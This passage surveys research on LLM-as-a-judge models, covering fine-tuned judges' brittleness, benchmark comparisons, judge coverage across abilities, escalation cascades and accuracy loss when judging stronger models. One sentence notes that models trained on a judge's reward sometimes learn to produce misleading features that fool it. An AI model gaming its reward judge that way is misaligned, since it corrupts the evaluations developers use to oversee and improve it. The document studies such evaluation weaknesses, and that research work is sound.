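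JudgeLM and PandaLM did worse when told to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict. Both kept to the output format from their training and gave no reasoning first. This is the clearest sign in the study that training had made a judge's behaviour inflexible. The effect of adding worked examples to the prompt is weaker evidence of damage from fine-tuning, because they lowered GPT-4's accuracy as well as JudgeLM's. On PandaLM's test, JudgeLM fell from 68.2% to 41.1% and GPT-4 from 75.8% to 64.9%.

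### Are these judges only classifiers?

Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning had turned the judges into "task-specific classifiers". A classifier assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, using whatever features predicted the label in its training data. It has no use for an instruction that asks for something else. To support this diagnosis, they took the training data of each judge and trained three new models on it:

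1. Vicuna-7B, which writes its verdict as text in the usual way.
2. Vicuna-7B with a new output layer that produces only a label or a score.
3. DeBERTa, a model about 20 times smaller that writes no text and also produces only a label or a score.

The three models did about equally well on three of the four test sets. Their accuracy was 81% to 82% on JudgeLM's test and 71% to 72% on PandaLM's, and their correlation with the labels on Prometheus's test was 0.83 to 0.85. On Auto-J's test, DeBERTa scored 31.7%, compared with 47.6% for the first model. Huang and colleagues think this is because DeBERTa accepts at most 512 tokens and many of Auto-J's examples are longer.

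The three models also disagreed with the labels on many of the same examples. On JudgeLM's test, their verdicts matched one another's with an F1 of 83% to 85%, but matched the labels with an F1 of only 68% to 72%. This could happen because the models learned the same shortcuts from the same data, or because they all learned to judge well and many of the labels were wrong.

The experiment shows that a simple classifier can pass these tests, so a high score doesn't prove that a judge understands what it is judging. It doesn't show that the full judges work the same way as the classifier. A child who has memorised the times tables up to twelve will score as well as one who knows how to multiply, unless the test includes larger numbers.

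The cross-tests and the new instructions tested the judges beyond what they were trained on, and the judges mostly did badly. But without results for the base models, we can't tell which abilities fine-tuning removed and which the judges never had. PandaLM's base model, the original LLaMA, hadn't been trained to follow instructions, so it would probably have ignored many of the new prompts too.

### Harder pairs and a comparison with base models

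*JudgeBench* provides some of the missing comparisons, on much harder pairs. The method for building them has four steps:

1. Collect difficult questions with checkable answers from university-level exams, logic puzzles, mathematics competitions and programming contests.
2. Have GPT-4o answer each question several times, and mark the answers with a program.
3. Keep only the questions that GPT-4o got right on some attempts and wrong on others, and pair a right response with a wrong one.
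4. Use a second model to find responses that the program rejected only because of their formatting, and discard them.

GPT-4o wrote both responses, so their style is little help in telling which is correct. Their average lengths are also almost identical, at 562 and 561 tokens.

Most of the early fine-tuned judges did badly on these pairs. *JudgeBench* describes them as well below a random baseline of 50%, but it requires the right verdict in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25%. JudgeLM-7B was at chance, with 25.1%. JudgeLM-33B, Auto-J and three versions of Prometheus 2 were above chance, with 35% to 40%. Only PandaLM was clearly below chance, at 13.1%.

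Many of the failures had little to do with reasoning. PandaLM called a tie in 479 of 700 comparisons, although every pair had exactly one correct response. One version of Prometheus 2 gave more than 200 invalid verdicts, including "10/10" and "Neither A nor B". JudgeLM-7B gave inconsistent verdicts on 60% of pairs when the order of the responses was swapped. JudgeLM and PandaLM were also limited to 2,048 tokens of input, so they often received responses with the beginning cut off.

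Two newer judges from the company Skywork did better than the Llama models from which Skywork had trained them.

| Model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.3% | 45.9% | 44.6% | 33.3% | 40.9% |
| Skywork judge, 8B | 51.3% | 54.1% | 73.2% | 33.3% | 53.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 51.3% | 49.0% | 60.7% | 52.4% | 52.3% |
| Skywork judge, 70B | 55.8% | 55.1% | 73.2% | 47.6% | 57.4% |

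Fine-tuning raised the smaller model's overall score by 12.6 points and the larger one's by 5.1, with the largest gains in mathematics and none in coding. The larger model's gain amounts to only 18 of the 350 pairs, so part of it may be due to chance.

The Skywork judges avoided the older judges' failures, giving a valid verdict every time and contradicting themselves on fewer than a fifth of the pairs. Skywork also started from newer models that could already follow instructions and read long inputs. Some of the gain may come from greater consistency, as some of J1's did, but *JudgeBench* does not report how often the untrained Llama models contradicted themselves.

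One of the old judges had even gained from fine-tuning. The smallest Prometheus 2 scored 34.9%, while its base model, Mistral-7B, scored about 7%. With one prompt, Mistral chose the first response in 624 of 700 comparisons, and with another it called a tie in 618. Mistral could hardly judge before fine-tuning, so it had little judging ability to lose.

Skywork also trained a reward model from an 8-billion-parameter Llama, and it scored 62.3%. *JudgeBench* takes this as a sign that developers can train a weak model to verify a stronger one's work. The gain over the base model's 40.9% looks larger than it is, because a reward model scores each response alone and can't contradict itself when the order changes, so guessing would give it 50%. The Skywork 8B judge scores almost the same, 62.9%, if it gets half credit for each pair on which it contradicted itself. Both could tell GPT-4o's correct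 responses from its incorrect ones, but not very reliably.

### Whether broader training prevents the damage

Developers of newer judges argue that the damage comes from narrow data and that fine-tuning on a broader mixture avoids it. *CompassJudger-1* (Cao, Lam and colleagues, 2024) varied the share of training data that contained only a verdict, with no explanation. As that share rose from 25% to 83%, the judge's score on RewardBench, which requires only a choice between two responses, rose from 81.0% to 83.4%. On JudgerBench, which also tests written critiques and verdicts in prescribed formats, the score peaked at 69.7% when the share was 66%. At 83%, it fell to 43.8%, a decline that a developer looking only at RewardBench would have missed.

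Mixing in general examples unrelated to judging helped the judge keep its other abilities. It raised the average score on four tests of general chat and instruction-following from 49.0% to 52.8%, while the judging score barely changed, going from 69.3% to 69.7%.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *CompassJudger-2*, used IFEval to test how well judges follow instructions. In this benchmark, a program can check whether each instruction was followed. The general model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 73.2%, but two judges of similar size, Con-J and RISE-Judge, scored 54.9% and 44.2%. CompassJudger-2, which was fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on general instructions as well as judging, scored 74.5%. This shows that fine-tuning a model to judge need not weaken its ability to follow instructions.

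RISE-Judge is a less clear case, because its low score on IFEval may reflect an ability it never fully acquired. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, trained it from the base version of Qwen2.5, which had not yet learned to follow instructions. They tried to keep it general by making about a fifth of its data ordinary chat and by varying the wording, criteria and language of the judging prompts. Their 32-billion-parameter version matched Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on general benchmarks, at 83.4% against 83.1%, and its accuracy on RewardBench changed little across three prompts. But Zhang and colleagues found that it scored 62.9% on IFEval, against 79.9% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, so good results in general knowledge and mathematics evidently don't guarantee that a judge will follow instructions.

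A broader mixture also has to vary in the right way. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge images on six data sets covering safety, visual quality and whether an image matches its description. Every training example involved judging a single image. They trained one version by supervised fine-tuning and another by reinforcement learning, and the two scored within two points of each other on five of the six data sets. They then had the judges compare two images on criteria used in training. The figures are F1 scores.

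| Judge | Match between image and text | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 59.4% | 73.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 55.8% | 49.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 60.6% | 82.2% |

Supervised fine-tuning made the judge much worse at comparing images for safety, even though it had trained on safety questions. Its six training data sets covered a variety of subjects but had no examples with a second image. This result is better evidence of real loss than the cross-tests by Huang and colleagues, because it includes a comparison with the model before fine-tuning.

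The judge trained by reinforcement learning avoided the loss, but it also wrote out its reasoning before each verdict, while the supervised judge learned from the labels alone. The written reasoning may therefore explain part of the difference. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) raises a similar objection to the popular claim that supervised fine-tuning memorises while reinforcement learning generalises. One influential experiment behind that claim gave the supervised model no long written reasoning to learn from, and another trained for a relatively short time.

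More training data does not always produce a better judge. *Training an LLM-as-a-Judge Model* (2025) reports that fine-tuning improved on the base model with every data mixture it compared, but that data from one kind of task could help or harm judging on another. The best model, trained on 3,200 selected examples, scored 0.41, compared with 0.40 for a model trained on the full set.

Specialist judges still have no consistent lead over general models. *JudgePanel* compared eight specialists with four general models on four benchmarks, and a general reasoning model with 70 billion parameters had a better average rank than any of the specialists. However, CompassJudger-2 beat its base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on all four benchmarks. *JudgePanel* also introduces a new judge with 14 billion parameters, which came first on every benchmark, but the main comparison leaves out its base model,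 so it is unclear how much the training contributed. *IF-RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether judges can tell how well a response follows complex instructions, found that strong general models significantly outperformed dedicated reward models.

The crudest failures, such as invalid verdicts and ignored prompts, therefore seem avoidable with a newer base model and more varied data. Smaller losses are harder to rule out. Singh and colleagues found that every judge they tested lost some accuracy on questions it had not seen in training.

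### Passing uncertain cases to a stronger model

Huang and colleagues addressed this by keeping the fine-tuned judge for the cases it handles well and sending the rest to GPT-4. They measured the judge's confidence by how strongly its probabilities favoured particular words as it wrote the verdict. They then subtracted the same measure for the base model, so that the result would reflect what the judge had learned from fine-tuning. GPT-4 judged only the half of the cases where the fine-tuned judge was less confident, which cut the cost of using GPT-4 by 50%.

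On average across four test sets, JudgeLM alone was right 69.7% of the time, GPT-4 alone 78.9%, and the combination 77.5%. Sending a random half of the cases to GPT-4 would have given about 74.3%, halfway between the two models. So most of the improvement over JudgeLM alone came from using GPT-4, and choosing which cases to send added about three points.

*Trust or Escalate* (2024) extends the idea to a series of judges, from the weakest and cheapest to the strongest. If a judge's confidence in a case is below a threshold, the case goes to the next judge. The method sets the thresholds to guarantee a given rate of agreement with people. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) is a later version that learns to estimate confidence. It used 500 cases to set the thresholds, and its weaker judges decided most of the Chatbot Arena pairs.

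These savings depend on having a better judge at the end of the series. Suppose a judge is confident about half the cases and gets 85% of those right, but only 55% of the rest, for 70% overall. If a stronger model gets 80% of the uncertain cases right, overall accuracy rises to 82.5%. If the only other model available also gets 55% of them right, accuracy stays at 70%. A developer testing the strongest model available will probably have no better judge for the uncertain cases, unless a rival model of similar strength happens to be good at them.

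A second judge may also repeat the first one's mistakes. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Rao and Callison-Burch with a judge called JEV and three low-priced language models. The three models repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors. Passing on JEV's uncertain cases saved money but was barely more accurate than using the best single judge. Even a stronger second model can't correct the first judge's confident errors, because it never receives those cases. Polished wrong answers can cause such errors, as they may have for the four judges on LLMBar.

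A stronger model can also prepare the judging for a weaker one. *RocketEval* (Wei, Wen and colleagues, 2025) does not fine-tune the small judge, because fine-tuning may weaken its already limited abilities. Instead, GPT-4o writes a checklist of five to ten questions for each request, and the small model answers them for every response. With Gemma-2-2B as the judge, the resulting ranking of models had a correlation of 0.965 with human preferences. But GPT-4o must be able to identify what a good response contains, and for the hardest requests to a leading model, there may be no other model that can. Huang and colleagues suggest sending the cases with the least confident judgments to people instead, which works only if people can judge them.

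## Which of the tested model's abilities a judge covers

A judge that grades a model's arithmetic well may grade its legal reasoning badly. Coverage is the range of the tested model's abilities on which the judge tells good outputs from bad at a stated level of reliability. To express it as a number, a developer lists the abilities, gives each a weight w so that the weights add up to 1, measures the judge's reliability r on each, and chooses a minimum level t. Then

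coverage at level t = Σ w × 1[r ≥ t],

where 1[…] equals one when the condition holds and zero otherwise. Average accuracy is Σ w × r, so a high figure on one ability can make up for a low figure on another. In the formula for coverage it can't.

The measure of reliability must count a judge's errors on both correct and incorrect responses. Otherwise, a judge that accepts everything will appear to cover whatever the tested model does well.

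### When a model improves where the judge is weak

A judge that is 92% accurate on eight of ten equally weighted abilities and 55% accurate on the other two has an average accuracy of 0.8 × 92% + 0.2 × 55% = 84.6%. Its coverage at the 90% level is 80%, because it reaches at least 90% accuracy on eight of the ten abilities.

A new model now improves only on the two abilities that the judge grades badly, and its success rate on each rises from 40% to 70%. The true overall gain is 0.2 × 30 = 6 points. If the judge is right 55% of the time on correct and incorrect responses alike, it accepts 55% of the correct ones and 45% of the incorrect ones. The measured success rate on these abilities therefore rises from 0.4 × 55% + 0.6 × 45% = 49% to 0.7 × 55% + 0.3 × 45% = 52%. A 3-point gain on a fifth of the abilities raises the overall score by 0.6 points, a tenth of the true gain.

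A different model might gain the same 6 points by improving 7.5 points on each of the eight abilities the judge grades well. The judge would measure that gain as about 5 points. If a model improved by only one point on each of those eight abilities, the judge would measure a gain of 0.7 points, which is still more than it would measure for the model that made large gains on the other two abilities. A leaderboard based on this judge would rank these last two models in the wrong order.

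The average accuracy of 84.6% does not show this. A judge with that accuracy on each of the ten abilities would report 4.2 points of the 6-point improvement whichever ability improved, even though its coverage at the 90% level would be zero.

The number of subjects in a benchmark doesn't measure coverage either. A judge tested on questions from 14 fields may fall below the required level in half of them. Subjects may also be the wrong way to divide up abilities, because a judge can fail on a familiar subject when the format changes. Wu and colleagues' image judge did, and the early judges that Huang and colleagues tested also did worst in unfamiliar formats. A useful list of abilities therefore has to include formats and types of error as well as subjects.

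### The share of cases a judge may decide

Statisticians use "coverage" more narrowly, for the share of cases a judge can decide while keeping its error rate below a set limit. The judge abstains when it isn't confident enough. To avoid confusion, this share is called the "decidable share" here.

The two measures can differ. Suppose the judge in the example is confident about every response on its eight good abilities and unsure about every response on the other two. Its error rate on the eight is 8%, so with an error limit of 10% it can decide at least 80% of cases. But the cases it leaves undecided include all those where the new model has improved, so a score based only on its decisions would show no gain.

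The share of cases a judge can decide depends on both the judge and the tested model. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) had judges with 4 to 14 billion parameters check answers to factual questions, with a guaranteed limit on the error rate. With that limit set at 20% and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model under test, the best judges could decide more than 80% of cases on two difficult question sets, while the smallest judge could decide fewer than 15%. When the tested model was a 70-billion-parameter Llama, the share fell for every judge. The best judge could decide only 53% of cases on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

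Letting the judges retrieve documents substantially increased the share of cases they could decide, and the small judge relied on the documents most. On an easier set, the 14-billion-parameter judge could decide 45% of cases from its own knowledge, while the 4-billion-parameter judge could decide 9%. Retrieval lets a judge check facts it doesn't know, but all of these questions were factual, so the results provide little evidence about judging proofs or advice.

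### One shared judge or several specialists

If a judge is weak on some abilities, a developer could train a separate specialist for each one. For example, with one training set, they could either train a single judge on all of it or divide it evenly among eight specialists.

Each specialist would see only an eighth of the examples. Much of what a judge has to learn is the same in every field, such as ignoring the order of the responses, not rewarding length, and recognising when two differently worded answers agree. A shared judge can learn these skills from all the examples.

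Even a small loss of accuracy can greatly reduce the share of cases a judge can decide. With an error limit of 5%, a judge can decide the quarter of cases it is most confident about if 4% of those verdicts are wrong. If the error rate in that quarter is 8%, the developer can rely only on a smaller group of the most confident verdicts, and there may not be one that is accurate enough. The developer would then have to send many more cases to people.

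This argument against specialists applies only when they divide a fixed training set. Xu and colleagues, for instance, trained FARE on examples from many tasks before specialising a version of it in code. *TinyJudge*, by Zeng, Liu and colleagues, instead uses an ensemble of lightweight specialists to judge requirements that a program can't check, such as tone.

Choosing which judges to call can also help. On one test in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026), the best single judge was right 62.5% of the time and a full panel was right 66.7% of the time. A policy that assigned judges by role and stopped early reached 68.4% with about three calls per case. On another test, adding judges barely helped or made results worse, and the policy kept a single strong judge.

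A set of specialist judges has another problem when the tested model is the strongest available. Something has to choose a specialist for each response, and the model may have a new ability that none of them covers.

### A strong judge that overlooks omissions

One might expect a stronger judge to cover everything a weaker one covers and more. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, tested this expectation by breaking down the accuracy of seven judges according to the type of error they had to notice. They built the test pairs as follows:

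1. They took 2,092 questions with known answers in medicine, law, science, mathematics, logic and general knowledge.
2. GPT-4o expanded short correct answers into explanations of three to five sentences.
3. GPT-4o wrote a second answer with one planted error. It invented a fact, reversed a logical relationship, turned a qualified claim into an absolute one, or left out an essential condition, such as the group of patients to whom a treatment applies.
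4. GPT-4o also produced a more polished version of each pair, and a version in which the wrong answer was about twice as long.

Each judge saw every pair in both orders and chose the better answer. The columns for the four errors use only the plain pairs.

| Judge | Overall | Invented fact | Reversed logic | Overclaim | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 97% | 99% | 99% | 86% |
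| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94% | 94% | 97% | 99% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 91% | 99% | 99% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 92% | 98% | 96% | 92% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80% | 81% | 93% | 97% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 80% | 95% | 97% | 94% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71% | 67% | 88% | 94% | 95% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge overall but the worst at noticing omissions. GPT-4o-mini was among the best at noticing them, even though it was the worst judge overall. If we treat the four types of error as equally weighted abilities, Sonnet covers three of them at the 90% level. Haiku and the two Gemini models cover all four but have lower overall scores.

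Much of Sonnet's overall lead came from judging correctly despite padding. It chose the right answer in both the plain and lengthened versions of a pair 93% of the time, compared with 62% for GPT-4o and 51% for GPT-4o-mini. On the four types of error alone, Sonnet averaged about 95%, no better than Haiku or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

An answer that leaves out a condition can still contain only true sentences, so a judge that looks for false statements will find nothing wrong with it. Strong judges may search more thoroughly for false statements and give less weight to completeness. Li and colleagues don't test this explanation. Their prompt asked for the answer that was more accurate, complete and reliable, but deliberately gave no detailed criteria. A judge told to look for missing conditions might do better.

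The result was less clear on harder pairs. Because most scores on the full set were close to the maximum, Li and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro make 139 pairs more difficult, regardless of which ones the judges had got wrong. Sonnet was still the best judge overall, at 76.3%, but it noticed 36.7% of the omissions, fewer than every other judge except Haiku. Llama-3.3-70B noticed 56.7% and GPT-4o-mini 51.7%. This set had only 30 omissions, so the margins of error are wide.

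Five of the seven judges also did worse than guessing on these omissions, probably because Gemini had added a minor flaw to the better answer in each pair and one or two true statements to the worse one. A judge could reasonably find the worse answer more informative, so some of these failures may be disagreements about what matters.

In a further check, Sonnet instead of GPT-4o wrote the planted errors for 200 of the questions. Sonnet was again the worst at detecting omissions, but the judges were only 10 points apart and Sonnet was now judging its own planted errors. Together, these tests give fairly good evidence that ability and coverage don't always rise together, but only weak evidence that strong judges are generally worse at detecting omissions. Judges with higher overall accuracy were mostly better at detecting invented facts.

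The ranking also changed with the material. On JudgeBench, where the pairs require more reasoning, mathematics and programming, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right in both orders 86.8% of the time and Sonnet 68.3%. On a version of JudgeBench with misleading features added to the responses, Haiku's scores fell by 47 points on average and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 11. A judge can therefore cover an ability in ordinary use but no longer cover it when responses contain misleading features. Models sometimes learn to produce such features when a judge supplies their training reward.

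All seven judges were general models that Li and colleagues prompted. Fine-tuning might teach a judge to notice omissions, since the skill applies to many subjects, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would.

### Small and large judges of agents' work

Size and coverage are also only loosely related when judges assess agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. In *PADMÉ*, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) compared 25 judges on 1,000 pairs of customer-service sessions from an airline, a bank, a shop and a telecoms company. For each pair, they ran the same agent twice, telling it to behave well, acceptably or badly on one criterion and using a different level each time. They labelled the session with the better instruction as the better one. They then had two small models compare the sessions, and discarded any pair on which either model disagreed with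 the label.

Each judge scored one session at a time from 0 to 1. It earned credit for a pair only if it gave the better session a higher score, so a tie counted as an error. The table shows some of the judges.

| Judge | Friendliness | Clarity | Task resolution | All pairs | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96% | 73% | 85% | 85.1% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 74% | 80% | 79.4% | 7.8% |
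| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 64% | 74% | 78.7% | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 69% | 64% | 77% | 70.0% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90% | 61% | 49% | 67.0% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 25% | 30% | 55% | 36.8% | 56.9% |

GPT-5.4-nano, one of OpenAI's smallest models, scored 0.7 points higher overall than the much more capable GPT-5.6 Sol. That difference is too small to mean much, but the two judges had different strengths. Sol was 13 points better at judging friendliness, while nano was 10 points better at judging clarity and 6 points better at judging whether the agent had resolved the customer's problem. If a judge must score at least 75% to cover a criterion, nano covers two of the three and Sol covers one. Even the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model judged task resolution better than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters.

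Larger models tended to be better judges. Among the 15 judges whose size is public, the rank correlation between total parameters and accuracy was 0.73. But accuracy was much more closely related to how often a judge gave both sessions the same score, with a correlation of −0.95 across all 25 judges. This is partly because ties counted as errors.

Qwen3-4B gave different scores to the two members of a pair in only 43% of pairs. On those it was right about 85% of the time, compared with about 83% for Sol on the pairs where Sol gave different scores. This comparison favors Qwen, since the pairs it scored differently were probably the easier ones. With half credit for ties, Qwen would score about 65% and Opus 5 about 87%, so the gap between them would shrink from 48 points to 22. Training a judge to use finer scores might close some of the gap, and would be easier than teaching it new knowledge.

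The results may understate the advantage of large judges. The filtering removed pairs that two small models got wrong, including any where only a larger model would have noticed the difference. Small models produced all the sessions, so most judges were not weaker than the models they judged. The labels also contain errors. In a sample of 104 pairs that passed both filters, the majority of three human annotators agreed with the label 85% of the time, so a judge that always agreed with the annotators' majority would score about the same as Opus 5.

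Averaged over all judges, accuracy was about 73% when one of the two sessions was meant to be bad, and 63% when the choice was between an acceptable session and a good one. Leading models produce relatively few plainly bad outputs, so their judges will mostly have to make the harder choice between acceptable and good.

### Distinctions a judge cannot draw

In Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, the limits of a judge become a matter of which inputs it can tell apart. The theory applies to any agent, human or machine, and begins with a function P that maps each input s to the agent's internal impression of it. Two inputs are equivalent for the agent when they leave the same impression:

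s ≡ s′ if and only if P(s) = P(s′).

This partitions all possible inputs into groups whose members the agent can't tell apart. The theory assumes that the input affects what the agent does only through the impression, so a verdict is some function g of P(s). If P(s) = P(s′), then g(P(s)) = g(P(s′)), and the agent must give the same verdict on both inputs.

For example, two contracts might be identical except that one says a tenant "may" give notice and the other says "must". If a judge doesn't distinguish between them, it has to apply the same standard to answers about either contract. Where the correct answers differ, it will accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. More examples, better instructions and a longer test won't help as long as the judge fails to make that distinction.

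Mahran calls a test gradable by a judge if cases the judge can't tell apart always have the same acceptable answers. He proves that a tested model that draws at least the distinctions the judge draws can distinguish cases well enough to pass every such test, provided each case has an acceptable answer. Passing therefore sets a minimum for what the tested model can distinguish, but no maximum. If a new model differs from the old one only in distinctions the judge doesn't draw, no test this judge can grade will show any of the improvement, whereas in the example of the ten abilities the judge's scores showed a tenth of the gain.

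A new judge extends what a group can distinguish if and only if it separates some pair of inputs that no other judge in the group separates. A judge that is worse on average can therefore be worth adding, as GPT-4o-mini might be alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for detecting omissions. But the theorem assumes that the group combines its judges' information perfectly. A majority vote would overrule a judge that was the only one to detect a missing condition.

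The bound is certain but often loose for language models. An agent that can copy out its input has, by definition, told it apart from every other input. Even a small model can usually repeat "may" in one case and "must" in the other, or 1874 and 1875 as the opening year of a railway. It then distinguishes them in the formal sense without knowing which answer is right. Mahran acknowledges this, and proves only that telling inputs apart is necessary for doing a task well, not that it is sufficient. Most of the failures described so far, from missing facts to ties, can happen even when the judge can tell the inputs apart.

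The theory also doesn't settle what effect training has. Mahran treats a fine-tuned model as a different agent with its own partition. The new partition may be finer or coarser than the old one, or it may gain some distinctions and lose others. Training may also leave the partition unchanged and alter only how the judge uses its impressions, which is closer to what Sun and colleagues found when their judge learned to use more of what it could already solve. Finding out which of these has happened requires measuring each ability separately.

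If the agent is the bare model, a reference answer is part of the input and doesn't change the partition. It replaces a pair of inputs the judge handles badly with a pair it handles better.

### Checking the training data for gaps

Measuring a judge after training can reveal which abilities it fails to cover, but by then the developer has paid for the training. In *Diagnosing Capability Gaps in Fine-Tuning Data*, Asgari Taghanaki, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe GoalCover, a method for finding gaps in the data beforehand. It has four steps:

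1. A language model asks the developer questions about the goal and divides it into subgoals small enough to assess separately.
2. A model scores every training example from 0 to 1 on how well it supports each subgoal, and explains the score.
3. For each subgoal with a low average score, another model reads the explanations for the low-scoring examples and summarises what is missing.
4. The system recommends what to add and can generate new examples for the gap.

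A judge's subgoals might include noticing a missing condition, finding the first false step in a proof, and preferring a plain correct answer to a polished wrong one. A training set with thousands of answer pairs on medicine and law could cover those subjects well and still contain hardly any pairs that differ only by an omission.

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues tested the method on data sets for medical questions, summaries of legislation and programming by removing examples that supported particular subgoals. The average score fell by 25.6% for the targeted subgoals and by 2.1% for the others. The scoring model could therefore recognise which examples supported which subgoal. This result doesn't show that a model trained on the reduced data would lack the corresponding ability.

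A second experiment did involve training, with Qwen-3-14B fine-tuned to summarise financial documents. A language-model judge rated the summaries out of 5. The rating was 3.77 with the original data, 4.12 with data filtered by GoalCover, and 4.20 when generated examples aimed at the gaps were added. These gains are useful, but they rest on a judge's ratings. Nobody has yet reported using GoalCover on training data for a judge.

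For a judge that covers many abilities, the number of examples that clearly support each ability is a better guide than the average score. If a set of 10,000 examples is divided equally among ten unrelated abilities, each ability might have 1,000 excellent examples but an average score of only 0.1 across the whole set. Adding 10,000 examples of something else would halve that average without removing anything the judge could learn from.

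Good training data doesn't guarantee coverage either. JudgeLM was trained on many factual questions but didn't learn the facts needed for new ones. A developer still has to test the finished judge on each ability with examples it hasn't seen, and small tests give only rough estimates of accuracy. If a judge is right on 45 of 50 cases, its true accuracy could plausibly be between 79% and 96%, so the test can't establish that it reaches 90%.

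The list of abilities also goes out of date. A list written for last year's model may omit what the new model has learned to do. Even on the listed abilities, the judge's reliability can change because of response shift, the difference between the outputs a judge trained on and those it must judge later. Singh and colleagues studied this difference.

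## Judging models stronger than those in the training data

Singh and colleagues describe the input of a pairwise judge as

X = Q × R × R,

where Q is the distribution of questions and R the distribution of responses, which appears twice because the judge sees two of them. Each can change without the other. A new edition of a mathematics competition changes Q, while a new model that answers last year's problems changes R. Measuring the two changes separately makes it possible to see how much accuracy a judge loses just because the tested models have improved.

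### Eighteen judges and two sets of responses

The main experiment used DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems. Nine models answered each problem 20 times. Four "weak" models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, were right on 17% to 26% of attempts. Five "strong" models, mostly newer and with up to 70 billion parameters, were right on 42% to 50%.

Singh and colleagues built two training sets of 70,000 response pairs each, one from weak models and one from strong models, using the same questions in both. They left out responses by the judge's own base model. Each pair contained a correct and an incorrect response from the same model, so a judge couldn't succeed by recognising which model usually does better.

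Singh and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B on each of two training sets, using SFT, DPO, and a combination that weights the two objectives equally. This produced 18 judges. Each judged 2,500 pairs from the weak models and 2,500 from the strong ones, in both orders, on questions that were not in its training set.

Let A(t, e) be the consistent accuracy of a judge trained on responses of type t and tested on responses of type e. Four differences describe how well a judge copes with a change in the responses:

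- FutureProof = A(weak, strong) − A(weak, weak), the change in accuracy when a judge trained on weak responses moves to strong ones.
- RefreshAdvantage = A(strong, strong) − A(weak, strong), the gain on strong responses from training on strong responses instead of weak ones.
- BackCompatibility = A(strong, weak) − A(weak, weak), the change in accuracy on weak responses when the newer judge replaces the older one.
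- CompatibilityShift = A(strong, weak) − A(strong, strong), the change in accuracy when a judge trained on strong responses moves to weak ones.

The table gives the accuracies behind these measures, which Singh and colleagues report in an appendix. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Base model and recipe | Trained on weak, tested on weak | Trained on weak, tested on strong | Trained on strong, tested on weak | Trained on strong, tested on strong |
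|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 46.1% | 41.9% | 44.1% | 42.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | 39.4% | 33.9% | 39.6% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, both | 58.5% | 55.3% | 57.6% | 59.3% |
| Ministral-8B, SFT | 45.9% | 41.9% | 42.6% | 43.9% |
| Ministral-8B, DPO | 56.4% | 54.9% | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Ministral-8B, both | 56.7% | 53.3% | 58.8% | 60.9% |
| Mistral-24B, SFT | 47.5% | 46.6% | 45.9% | 47.7% |
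| Mistral-24B, DPO | 68.6% | 65.4% | 66.3% | 69.7% |
| Mistral-24B, both | 71.4% | 65.2% | 68.5% | 71.1% |
| Average | 54.5% | 50.9% | 53.4% | 55.0% |

All nine judges trained on weak responses did worse on strong ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Training on strong responses instead raised accuracy on them in every case, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. Ministral-8B with the combined recipe gained the most. The paper's text names Mistral-24B with DPO instead, but that judge gained 4.4 points. With 2,500 pairs, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about two points, so the smallest differences in the table could be due to chance.

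The recipe and the base model mattered more than the age of the training data. When judging strong responses, Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.3% with the combined recipe and weak training data, but 42.2% with SFT and strong training data. Mistral-24B trained with DPO on weak responses beat every 8-billion-parameter judge trained on strong ones. A developer with an old judge may gain more from a better base model or recipe than from newer training pairs, though the best judge in the table had all three.

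### Harder mistakes or unfamiliar ones

Some of the drop must come from a mismatch between the responses a judge trained on and those it has to judge. If the only cause were that strong models' mistakes are harder to spot, judges trained on strong responses should do better on weak ones, but eight of the nine did worse. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B with SFT.

A simple calculation roughly separates the effect of difficulty from the effect of unfamiliarity. Suppose strong responses are harder to judge by d points, and a judge loses m points on an unfamiliar type of response. A judge trained on weak responses then loses d + m points when it moves to strong ones. A judge trained on strong responses changes by d − m points when it moves to weak ones, because the task gets easier but the responses become unfamiliar. On average, the first loss was 3.6 points and the second change was −1.6 points,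 which gives a loss of 1.0 point from difficulty and 2.6 points from unfamiliarity.

The results before training suggest that difficulty matters more than this. The three base models were already 2.7 to 4.7 points less accurate on strong responses than on weak ones, an average gap of 3.5 points. Training on weak responses raised accuracy by 19.4 points on weak responses and 19.3 on strong ones, so nearly all of the improvement carried over and the gap barely changed. Training on strong responses raised accuracy by 18.3 points on weak responses and 23.3 on strong ones.

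The two calculations disagree because the first assumes that training doesn't change how much harder strong responses are to judge. Training may change this, for instance by teaching a judge to check the kinds of steps where strong models go wrong. Either way, training on strong responses improved the judging of strong responses by an average of 4.1 points. Differences in difficulty can't explain this gain, because the judges were compared on identical pairs.

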